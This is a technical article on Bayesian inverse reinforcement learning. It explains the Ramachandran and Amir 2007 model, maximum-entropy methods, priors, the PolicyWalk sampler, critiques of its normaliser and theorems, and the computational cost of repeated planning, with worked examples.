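# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Gaussian-process rewards and the cost of repeated planning

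## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour, such as the routes of taxi drivers or the control movements of a helicopter pilot. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, on the assumption that the agent acts to make the total over time large. Bayesian IRL, which dates from 2007, returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, so a user can see how much the behaviour leaves open. To judge whether a candidate reward explains the behaviour, a program normally has to solve a planning problem to find how an expert with that reward would act. The inference may repeat this for thousands of candidates, which can take a lot of computation.

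### Planning for a known reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It consists of sets of states and actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) lets the reward depend on the state alone, because demonstrations usually carry little information about what the actions themselves are worth. Other papers assign a reward to each state-action pair.

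A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,π(s)) V^π(s′)

The Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action whose Q-value no other action exceeds. The Q-values of an optimal policy, Q*, therefore obey

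Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

Q* appears on both sides of the equation, so a program cannot calculate it directly. Value iteration starts from a guess, usually zero everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values stop changing.

A corridor of three cells illustrates the procedure. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Cell 3 has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. After one sweep the values of the three cells are 0, 0 and 1; after two they are 0, 0.9 and 1.9; after three, 0.81, 1.71 and 2.71. The reward spreads backwards one cell per sweep, and the values settle at 8.1, 9 and 10. In cell 2, stepping right then has a Q-value of 9 and stepping left has one of 7.29. The remaining error shrinks by a tenth with each sweep, so getting within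 0.01 of the final values takes 66 sweeps, and every sweep visits every state, action and possible successor. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, reaches the same answer and often needs fewer rounds, but it also needs a separate planning run for each reward function.

### The inverse problem

Planning goes from a reward to behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed the reverse problem for machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces his statement of the problem, in which the learner must determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment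 that includes the agent's body. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms. Two of them assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, and a third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is the realistic case. All three take the transition probabilities as input.

People infer rewards for two reasons. In what Ramachandran and Amir call reward learning, the reward itself is of interest, as when a biologist models how an animal learns or a poker program estimates what a human opponent cares about besides money. In apprenticeship learning, the learner uses the inferred reward to find a good policy of its own.

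An apprentice can infer the expert's reward, instead of copying the expert's actions directly, so that it can adapt when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a small change in the noise of the transitions can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and the learner only has to plan again. This argument holds only if the learner has found the right reward.

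### What the behaviour leaves open

Suppose every state has a reward of zero. Every policy then earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The all-zero reward therefore fits any behaviour, and a method that only requires the expert's behaviour to be optimal under the reward may return it.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation makes the value of each state a weighted sum of the rewards. Requiring the expert's action to have a Q-value at least as high as each alternative therefore gives a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, one for each state and each action the expert did not choose there. Any reward that satisfies them all is a solution, and so is any positive multiple of a solution or sum of two solutions.

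If the expert in the corridor always steps right, the inequalities reduce to R(2) ≤ R(3) and R(1) ≤ 0.9 R(3) + 0.1 R(2). A reward of 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere satisfies both. So does a penalty of 1 in cell 1 with 0 elsewhere, and so does a positive reward in cell 3 with half that amount in cell 1 and none in cell 2. Even after observing the expert's action in every cell, the learner cannot determine whether the expert likes cell 3 or dislikes cell 1.

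Ramachandran and Amir use an MDP with four states to show that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In state s1, the expert's action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The other actions are deterministic, and the expert keeps returning to s1. A high reward at s1 would explain this, but so would a high reward at s2 or s3, since the expert's action in s1 has a 0.3 chance of reaching each of them. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the behaviour doesn't justify choosing a single reward function, so the learner needs a probability distribution over reward functions.

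Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that other differences matter, though perhaps only in places where nobody has watched the expert. If a wall is put between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor, the expert who likes cell 3 can no longer reach it and has no preference between the other two cells, while the expert who dislikes cell 1 still avoids it. An apprentice that had inferred the wrong one of these rewards would have matched the demonstrations perfectly until the wall went up. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward, as Russell observed in 1998 (cited in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021).

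The ambiguity also makes methods harder to score. The numerical distance between the inferred and the true reward can be large when the two differ only in scale, and tiny when one crucial state has the wrong sign. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend finding the best policy for the inferred reward and measuring how far its value under the true reward falls below that of the expert's policy. Most experiments in the field use some version of this measure. It works only on test problems where the true reward is known, and it can be zero even when the inferred reward is wrong.

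### Two early rules for choosing one reward

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred the one that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives, an idea later called maximum margin. Because the conditions are linear, a linear program can find this reward efficiently, provided the size of the rewards is limited. Without a limit, multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margin tenfold. In the corridor, a simple version keeps each reward between −1 and 1 and maximises the total gap in Q-value between stepping right and stepping left. It returns −1, −1 and 1, which makes the first two cells as bad as the third is good. Nothing in the demonstrations requires this, so the single answer depends as much on the rule as on the expert's behaviour.

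Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), aimed to match the expert's performance instead of recovering the true reward. They took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as a car's speed or lane. A policy that accumulates the same expected total of every feature as the expert's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. But many policies, and mixtures of policies, can match these totals.

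Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice among them by a principle from statistics: of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, which commits itself to nothing beyond the match. In a world without random transitions, the probability of a path ζ then depends only on the reward collected along it:

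P(ζ) = exp(reward of ζ) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The model therefore allows for mistakes by the expert. This is an advantage over margin methods, which run into trouble when the expert is imperfect and no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative.

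A program cannot list every path, since their number grows exponentially with their length, but it can get the same probabilities state by state. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), whose method builds on this model, use the following form:

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_soft(s,a)

P(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))

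The second line is the soft Bellman backup. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation to the maximum. For two actions with soft Q-values of 2 and 1, it gives 2.31 where the ordinary maximum gives 2, and the better action has a probability of 0.73. The 2008 derivation handled random transitions only by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed that assumption by modelling an agent that learns the outcome of an action only after taking it. They also pointed out that using the ordinary maximum instead turns the recursion into value iteration. Computing the soft values is therefore a form of planning and takes a similar amount of computation to value iteration.

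The soft values differ from Q* in a way that affects what a learner infers. If three routes between two places are equally good and two of them share the first turn, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. It does so because the soft value of the shared turn is higher by log 2, which accounts for the two routes that follow it. A model that scores each action by its Q*-value, as Bayesian IRL does, gives the two first turns equal probability, so the lone route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regarded this as a defect, since a route's probability then depends on how the road branches.

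They tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. They trained the models on a fifth of the trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the maximum-entropy prediction overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the model based on Q*, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The differences were statistically significant, but the two probabilistic models differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

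Maximum entropy became the dominant approach, and most methods in this family share a structure that Osa and colleagues set out. An outer loop adjusts the reward, and an inner loop solves a planning problem, or something close to one, to find the behaviour that the adjusted reward produces. The result is still a single reward function. The model assigns probabilities to the expert's choice of path but does not represent the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

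### Bayes' rule and two ways of computing with it

Bayesian inference puts that doubt at the centre. It starts from a prior P(R), a distribution that expresses what the learner believes about the reward before it sees any data. The likelihood P(D|R) is the probability that an expert with reward R would produce the demonstrations D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the data:

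P(R|D) = P(D|R) P(R) / P(D)

Suppose two candidate rewards for the corridor, one favouring cell 3 and the other cell 1, start at even odds, and a step right from cell 2 has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Observing one such step moves the odds to 9 to 1, and a second moves them to 81 to 1. If the second candidate instead gave every observed step the same probability as the first, no number of steps would move the odds from their prior value. The ambiguity of the inverse problem therefore appears as spread in the posterior that more data doesn't remove, and the relative probabilities of rewards that the data can't distinguish come entirely from the prior.

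The denominator, P(D), is hard to compute because it is the average of the likelihood over every reward function the prior allows. A reward function assigns a value to each state of the MDP, so with 20 states and ten possible values for each, there are 10^20 reward functions to average over. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing P(D) by taking a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, the program proposes a small change to the current reward and computes the ratio of the posterior density at the new point to the density at the old one, in which P(D) cancels. If the ratio is above one, the program accepts the change; otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the list of visited rewards serves as a sample from the posterior. However, neighbouring entries in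 the list resemble each other, so a chain of 10,000 steps may carry no more information than a few hundred independent draws, which is why researchers count effective samples. A walk can also stay near one peak of the posterior and miss another.

Variational inference replaces the walk with an optimisation. The user picks a family of simple distributions, for instance Gaussians with an adjustable mean and variance for each state's reward, and the program searches the family for the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The program cannot compute that divergence directly, because it contains the same intractable P(D). As Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, explain, it can reach the same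 optimum by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

E_q[log P(D|R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R))

The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Optimisation is usually faster than sampling, but the chosen family of distributions limits how accurate the result can be. A single Gaussian fitted to a posterior with two separate peaks will typically cover only one of them and greatly underestimate the uncertainty. Optimisation also still requires repeated planning, because it evaluates the likelihood at many sampled rewards, as the random walk does, and in the standard model each likelihood requires a new set of Q-values.

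## 2007: a probability distribution over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir, then at the University of Illinois, developed the first Bayesian method for IRL. They proposed a likelihood that most of the field still uses in some form, a range of priors, and a sampling procedure, PolicyWalk, that reuses earlier planning where possible.

### The model of the expert

Their model assumes that the expert is trying to maximise the total reward under R, and so is not, for example, taking random actions to explore. It also assumes that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state and not on the time or on what happened earlier. Once the reward is fixed, each observed action is independent of the others, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each choice. The learner therefore doesn't need complete trajectories. *Efficient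 Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the demonstrations can be fragments, or single decisions with gaps between them.

An expert who never made mistakes would always pick an action with the highest Q*-value. To allow for mistakes, Ramachandran and Amir let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q*-value:

P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Z

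The rationality coefficient β expresses how much confidence the learner has in the expert's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows the expert's choices approach optimal. Physicists use the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, for the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy, which is why later papers call the expert Boltzmann-rational. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β can be interpreted only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. In the 2007 model, the user supplies the value of β.

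For the probabilities in a state to add up to one, Z must be the sum of exp(βQ*(s,b)) over every available action b. The complete formula is known as a softmax. Multiplying it over the observed pairs, and then by the prior, gives the posterior up to a constant:

P(R|D) ∝ P(R) Π_(s,a)∈D [ exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)) ]

### A worked example

Suppose one action leads from a starting state s0 to state A and the other to state B, and an agent that enters A or B stays there forever. The discount factor γ is 0.9, β is 0.2, and the reward in s0 is 0. Staying in A forever is worth r_A + 0.9r_A + 0.81r_A + … = 10r_A. Since A is one step away, this value is discounted once, so the action leading to A has a Q*-value of 9r_A. The action leading to B likewise has a Q*-value of 9r_B, so the difference between them is 9(r_A − r_B).

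The learner considers four candidate rewards, equally likely at first, and then watches the expert go to A three times.

| Candidate (r_A, r_B) | Q*-value gap | Probability of going to A once | Three times | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 0.858 | 0.632 | 0.454 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 0.858 | 0.632 | 0.454 |
| (0, 1) | −9 | 0.142 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.090 |

Three observations nearly eliminate the candidate that favours B. The candidate under which the expert is indifferent loses probability more slowly, because an indifferent expert would still go to A half the time. Seven more trips to A would reduce its probability to about 0.2%. The first two candidates stay equally probable however long the learner watches, because they differ by a constant, which cancels out of every comparison between A and B. Only a different kind of choice could separate them,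 such as one between A and a third destination known to be worth 1.5.

### The normaliser

The 2007 paper calls Z "the appropriate normalizing constant" and does not write it as a sum over actions. It merges Z with the denominator of Bayes' rule, P(D), and drops both on the ground that MCMC needs only ratios of densities. This is correct for P(D), which is the same for every reward. But Z depends on the Q*-values and therefore on R, so it does not cancel when the program compares two rewards.

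In the example, leaving out Z makes each candidate's score exp(0.2 × 3 × 9r_A), or exp(5.4r_A). The candidate (2, 1) then gets 99.5% of the posterior and (1, 0) gets 0.4%, although both predict the same behaviour. The simplified formula gives more probability to rewards that are high overall, whether or not they explain the expert's choices. With a uniform prior on a bounded range, its value is highest when every state has the maximum reward, whatever the expert did, even though that reward gives the expert no reason to prefer one action to another.

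Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, studied the same omission in a related model, which scores a robot's whole trajectory by its total reward. In one example, a person teaches a robot to hold a cup horizontally, and the robot considers two candidate rewards. Under the reward for a horizontal cup, the person's demonstration scores −5, the best possible score. Under the reward for a vertical cup, it scores about −1.6, the worst possible. Because −1.6 is higher than −5, a robot that ignores the normaliser concludes that the person wants the cup vertical. They prove that leaving out the normaliser is harmless if it has the same value for every candidate reward. They also simulated 100 people teaching each of three tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), with three demonstrations per person. Ignoring the normaliser gave the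 least accurate rewards in all three tasks.

Most later papers write out the full softmax. Choi and Kim did so in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) when they described the 2007 model, and so do *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024). In *KD-BIRL* (2023), Mandyam, Li and colleagues give the 2007 likelihood only as a proportionality, which leaves open whether it is a full softmax. Using the full softmax adds very little computation when there are few actions, because planning for a reward produces the Q*-values of all the actions at once.

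### What the priors assume

When the user knows nothing about how the rewards of different states are related, Ramachandran and Amir draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The choice of distribution reflects the kind of task the user expects.

A uniform prior between −R_max and R_max expresses no preference within those limits. For users who don't want to set a limit, the paper suggests giving every real number the same density. This prior doesn't integrate to one, which statisticians often accept as long as the posterior does. Here the posterior doesn't either, because adding any constant to all the rewards leaves the softmax likelihood unchanged. Equally plausible rewards therefore extend to infinity, and a random walk would drift among them without settling.

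Gaussian and Laplace priors suit problems in which most states have a reward close to zero, but they penalize large rewards differently. The logarithm of the Gaussian density falls with the square of the reward, so one state with a reward of 2 lowers it as much as four states with a reward of 1. The logarithm of the Laplace density falls in proportion to the reward's size, so the same state lowers it only as much as two states with a reward of 1. The Laplace prior therefore gives a smaller penalty to a reward function that is zero almost everywhere and large in a few places.

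In planning problems, a few goal states should have high rewards and the rest low or negative ones. For these problems, the paper proposes a Beta prior whose density rises towards both ends of the reward range. The printed formula only partly fits these expectations, because it runs from 0 to R_max, which rules out negative rewards, and is symmetric, so on average it puts half the states in the upper half of the range. A Beta distribution with more weight on low rewards would be closer.

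The last prior drops the assumption of independence. Ramachandran and Amir consider adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids traps and guards. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in a single fact are neighbours, and they probably have similar rewards, since it no longer matters whether the door is locked once the agent has picked up the treasure. To express this, the paper borrows the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with those next to them:

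P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With the minus signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to favour similar rewards. An observation in one state then also provides information about states the expert never visited, which under an independent prior happens only through the planning equations.

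### PolicyWalk

Neither the posterior nor its mean has a simple formula, even for a uniform prior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample. They lay a grid with spacing δ over the space of reward functions and let an MCMC walk move between neighbouring points. A direct implementation would solve a planning problem at every point it considers. PolicyWalk carries the current optimal policy along and plans again only when that policy stops being optimal:

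1. Pick a random reward R on the grid and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring grid points, R̃, at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward R̃. For a fixed policy, these are linear functions of the rewards, so this takes no search over policies.
4. Check whether any action in any state now has a higher Q-value than the action that π picks there. If none does, π is still optimal and its Q-values are the optimal ones.
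5. If some action does, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get a new optimal policy and its Q-values.
6. Accept or reject R̃ by the usual MCMC rule, using the ratio of the posterior density at R̃ to that at R, and return to step 2.

The average of the rewards along the walk estimates the posterior mean.

The corridor of three cells shows why this saves work. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the best policy is to step right everywhere, and it stays optimal as long as the reward of cell 1 is at most 0.9 and the other two don't change. If δ is 0.1 and the walk keeps raising the reward of cell 1, the first nine increases pass the check in step 4. The tenth raises the reward to 1.0, which makes staying in cell 1 worth 10 and moving to cell 3 worth only 9.1. Policy iteration then changes the policy only in cell 1 and finishes after one revision.

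Ramachandran and Amir expected this to be typical, with each new optimal policy differing only slightly from the old one. They also proved that the walk converges in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states if the prior is uniform and the rewards are small enough. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still used PolicyWalk as its sampling baseline.

### Getting one reward or one policy from the posterior

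A user often needs a single answer. For reward learning, the best estimate depends on how the user measures error. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, while the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. Another common choice is the MAP estimate, which is the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, and the highest one may not represent the rest.

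Their Theorem 2 states that when the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, Ng and Russell's earlier method returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. Besides separating the expert's action from the alternatives, that method subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards. This penalty pushes most rewards to zero, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. It accounts for the prior in the theorem, because the logarithm of a Laplace prior is a penalty of the same form.

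Theorem 2 is best read as an explanation of the penalty, because its claim of full equivalence with Ng and Russell's method needs conditions that the paper does not state. The paper omits the proof for lack of space, and the printed likelihood contains nothing about the actions that the expert rejected. In the corridor with rewards between −1 and 1 and a weak penalty, Ng and Russell's rule gives −1, −1 and 1, while the printed posterior is highest at 1, 1 and 1. Restoring the normaliser brings the rejected actions back, but the two objectives still differ because a softmax gains almost nothing from widening a gap in value that is already large, whereas Ng and Russell's objective keeps growing with the gap. Choi and Kim proved exact correspondences between MAP estimation and several earlier methods, including maximum entropy and Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, but they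 gave each method its own likelihood.

Theorem 3 concerns apprenticeship learning, in which the apprentice must commit to one policy without knowing the true reward. The apprentice's loss in each state is the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of its own policy. According to the theorem, the apprentice minimises its expected loss by planning once, for the posterior mean of the reward.

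The argument depends on linearity. For a fixed policy π, the Bellman equation gives the values of all the states as

V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix and T^π holds the transition probabilities under π. The value in each state is thus a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on the policy and not on R. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the expected value of π over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value in every state at once. The value of the best policy for the true reward doesn't depend on what the apprentice does, so this policy also has the lowest expected loss in every state.

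In the A/B example, the posterior means are 1.36 for r_A and 0.46 for r_B, so the apprentice should go to A. Going there loses 9 if the true reward is (0, 1) and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is about 0.02, compared with about 8.2 for going to B. The apprentice needs only the posterior mean, so the tie between (1, 0) and (2, 1) does no harm here.

Theorem 3 is broader than this argument supports. It measures the overall loss by a p-norm of the losses in the separate states and is stated for all p. The proof works for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the losses, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For p = 2, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, and minimising the expected loss in each state no longer guarantees the minimum expected overall loss. The printed proof moves from the separate states to the overall loss without an argument,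 and a small example shows that this step fails.

Suppose that the apprentice chooses between A and B in one state and between C and D in another, that all four destinations are absorbing, and that γ is again 0.9. Two rewards are equally likely:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Planning for the mean leads to A and D. Whichever reward is true, the apprentice then loses 9 in one of the two states and nothing in the other, so its expected loss is 9 for every p. If it chooses A and C instead, it loses nothing under reward 1, but 9 in one state and 10.8 in the other under reward 2. With p = 1 the expected loss of this policy is 9.9, so planning for the mean is better, in line with the theorem. With p = 2 it is 7.0, so planning for the mean is no longer the best choice. The 2-norm favours policies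 whose mistakes occur under the same reward.

This does little damage in practice, because the linear argument covers any weighted sum of the losses, including the expected loss from a random starting state, the form that later papers use. For example, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the linear argument to find the policy with the lowest expected regret.

Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees a good result only on average over the posterior. Choi and Kim constructed a case where the posterior mean gives the wrong policy for the true reward. Five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the expert tries to move right everywhere. The learner is given the optimal action in every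 state and the three middle rewards, and its prior is centred on the true values of the other two. Yet an optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action in the first state, while the MAP estimate gives the correct policy in every state. With a uniform prior, the policy for the mean is also wrong in the second state.

Choi and Kim's explanation is that the mean averages over infinitely many rewards that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour. This objection is convincing if the expert never errs, but the Boltzmann model assumes that the expert sometimes does. A reward that makes one observed action suboptimal may then still be the true one, and the apprentice is right to take it into account. A higher β encodes the belief that the expert is nearly perfect and reduces the weight of the inconsistent rewards.

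### The experiments of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from Gaussian distributions. They simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One learned its policy by Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from trial and error, but they kept it from fully converging, so its policy was only reasonably close to optimal. The other looked a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the problem required. Neither expert chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, so the tests show how the method performs when its model of the expert is only roughly right. The prior was also wrong, because PolicyWalk used a uniform prior although the rewards were Gaussian.

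They compared their results with those of Ng and Russell's method, using the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the policy loss with p = 1. The Bayesian method did substantially better on both measures, for both kinds of expert. The comparison favoured it in some respects, since Ng and Russell's method assumes an optimal expert and neither expert was optimal. The distance between rewards also penalises harmless differences in scale and is close to the quantity that a posterior mean minimises by design, so the policy loss is more informative. The paper gives neither β nor the length of the demonstrations, so it is hard to judge how much data the method needed.

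Ramachandran and Amir also tested the posterior itself. For an MDP with 16 states, they collected the generated rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. The distribution of these rewards is what the learner ought to believe after seeing that trajectory. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrary states from this collection beside samples from PolicyWalk and judged the two sets to be very close. This is the right kind of check for a method meant to represent uncertainty, but it covers only two rewards in one small problem, and the comparison was by eye.

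For the adventure games, they filled dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian ones. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards. The dungeons had the structure that the prior assumes, so the result shows that correct background knowledge helps but reveals little about what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

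Ramachandran and Amir left open how well an inferred reward works for a learner whose transition probabilities differ from the expert's, and their experiments did not test it.

### A joint prior on rewards and policies

The 2007 model goes straight from a reward to the probabilities of actions, with a β that the user has to guess. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, inserted a step between the two. They place one prior on the reward and a second on the policy that an agent with that reward might follow. The demonstrations depend on the reward only through the policy, so the joint posterior is

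P(R,π|D) ∝ P(D|π) P(π|R) P(R)

The middle factor represents how well the learner expects the agent to pursue its own goals. It can take any form, including a distribution over how far the policy falls short of the optimum. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restricted it to softmax policies and gave β a gamma prior, a standard distribution for positive quantities. The learner then infers the expert's reliability along with the reward. If the expert often contradicts earlier choices, a low β becomes more probable and the posterior over rewards widens. The data alone cannot distinguish a high β from large rewards, so the priors on β and the rewards have to determine the scale of each.

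Their first sampler is simpler than PolicyWalk. At each step, it draws a new reward and a new β from their priors, plans for that reward, forms the softmax policy, and calculates the probability of the demonstrations under that policy. Because the proposals come from the prior, the standard acceptance rule reduces to comparing this probability with that of the current candidate. The printed algorithm also divides by the prior density, which would cancel the prior's effect. Each proposal is unrelated to the last, so the sampler cannot save work by starting from the previous policy. A second sampler also infers the sequence of rewards the agent received, but requires a strong assumption about how rewards vary at random.

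Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared both samplers with Ng and Russell's linear program, a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire, and a version of the 2007 method. They used 100 random general MDPs and 100 random mazes. The demonstrators followed softmax policies, and each learner then adopted the best policy for the reward it had inferred. The first sampler's policies consistently outperformed the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. This is possible because an inferred reward can filter out the demonstrator's mistakes. In the A/B example, a demonstrator with the reward (1, 0) still goes to B 14% of the time, while a learner that has correctly inferred the preference never does. The three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average and were often much worse.

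Reports of the 2007 method's performance differ. Ramachandran's *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) cites a comparison in which it was the best general IRL algorithm. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that the method improved only slightly on whatever reward it started from, so they started it from the linear program's solution, as Ramachandran had advised. They called its exponential likelihood "ad hoc" and "probably the weakest point", and attributed its poor results to a restrictive prior.

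The missing normaliser is another possible explanation. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give an acceptance rule for the 2007 method that compares only the exponentials of the summed Q-values, whereas their own samplers use the full softmax. A walk that follows the first rule drifts towards rewards that are high everywhere, so its starting point would matter a great deal. Their experiment also changed the treatment of β and matched the demonstrators to their own model, so we cannot tell from it how much of the improvement came from the joint prior.

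## 2007 to 2012: the cost of repeated planning and the first ways to reduce it

Sampling a posterior over rewards takes time, whatever prior and likelihood the user has chosen. For a sampler that plans at every step, the total is roughly a product of three quantities:

running time ≈ (chain steps per effective sample) × (effective samples needed) × (time to plan once)

The number of steps per effective sample depends on how far the chain moves in each step. PolicyWalk changes one state's reward by one grid spacing, so with 100 states it needs at least 100 steps to change every reward once, and many more before its position is nearly independent of where it started. The number of samples needed depends on what they are used for. The error in an estimated posterior mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of effective samples, so 1,000 of them reduce it to about 3% of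 the posterior's standard deviation. But a user who cares about the worst 5% of cases has only 50 relevant samples out of those 1,000. If each effective sample takes 100 steps and each planning run takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 effective samples take nearly three hours.

### What one planning run costs

A sweep of value iteration takes one multiplication for each combination of state, action and successor, or |S|²|A| in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The error is at most R_max/(1−γ) at the start, and each sweep multiplies it by γ or less. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about

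|S|²|A| × 1/(1−γ) × log( R_max / ((1−γ)ε) )

operations. The factor 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In the three-cell corridor, 66 sweeps were enough when γ was 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes 917.

The running time of policy iteration usually depends much less on γ. Each round solves |S| linear equations to evaluate the current policy, which takes about |S|³ operations, and then compares all the actions, which takes another |S|²|A|. A few rounds are normally enough, although the proven upper bound on their number is of order |S||A|/(1−γ) times a logarithm of 1/(1−γ).

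Both costs are polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) models a small helicopter in two dimensions with six variables: two positions, an angle and the rate of change of each. Dividing each variable into only 20 values would give 64 million states.

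### Where PolicyWalk saves planning

PolicyWalk plans again only when its current policy π stops being optimal. Until then, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights are fixed, so a program can store them in a table. When a step changes one reward by δ, each Q-value changes by δ times one entry of the table, so updating all of them takes |S||A| multiplications. With 144 states and four actions, that is 576 multiplications, compared with about three million to solve the equations in one round of policy iteration.

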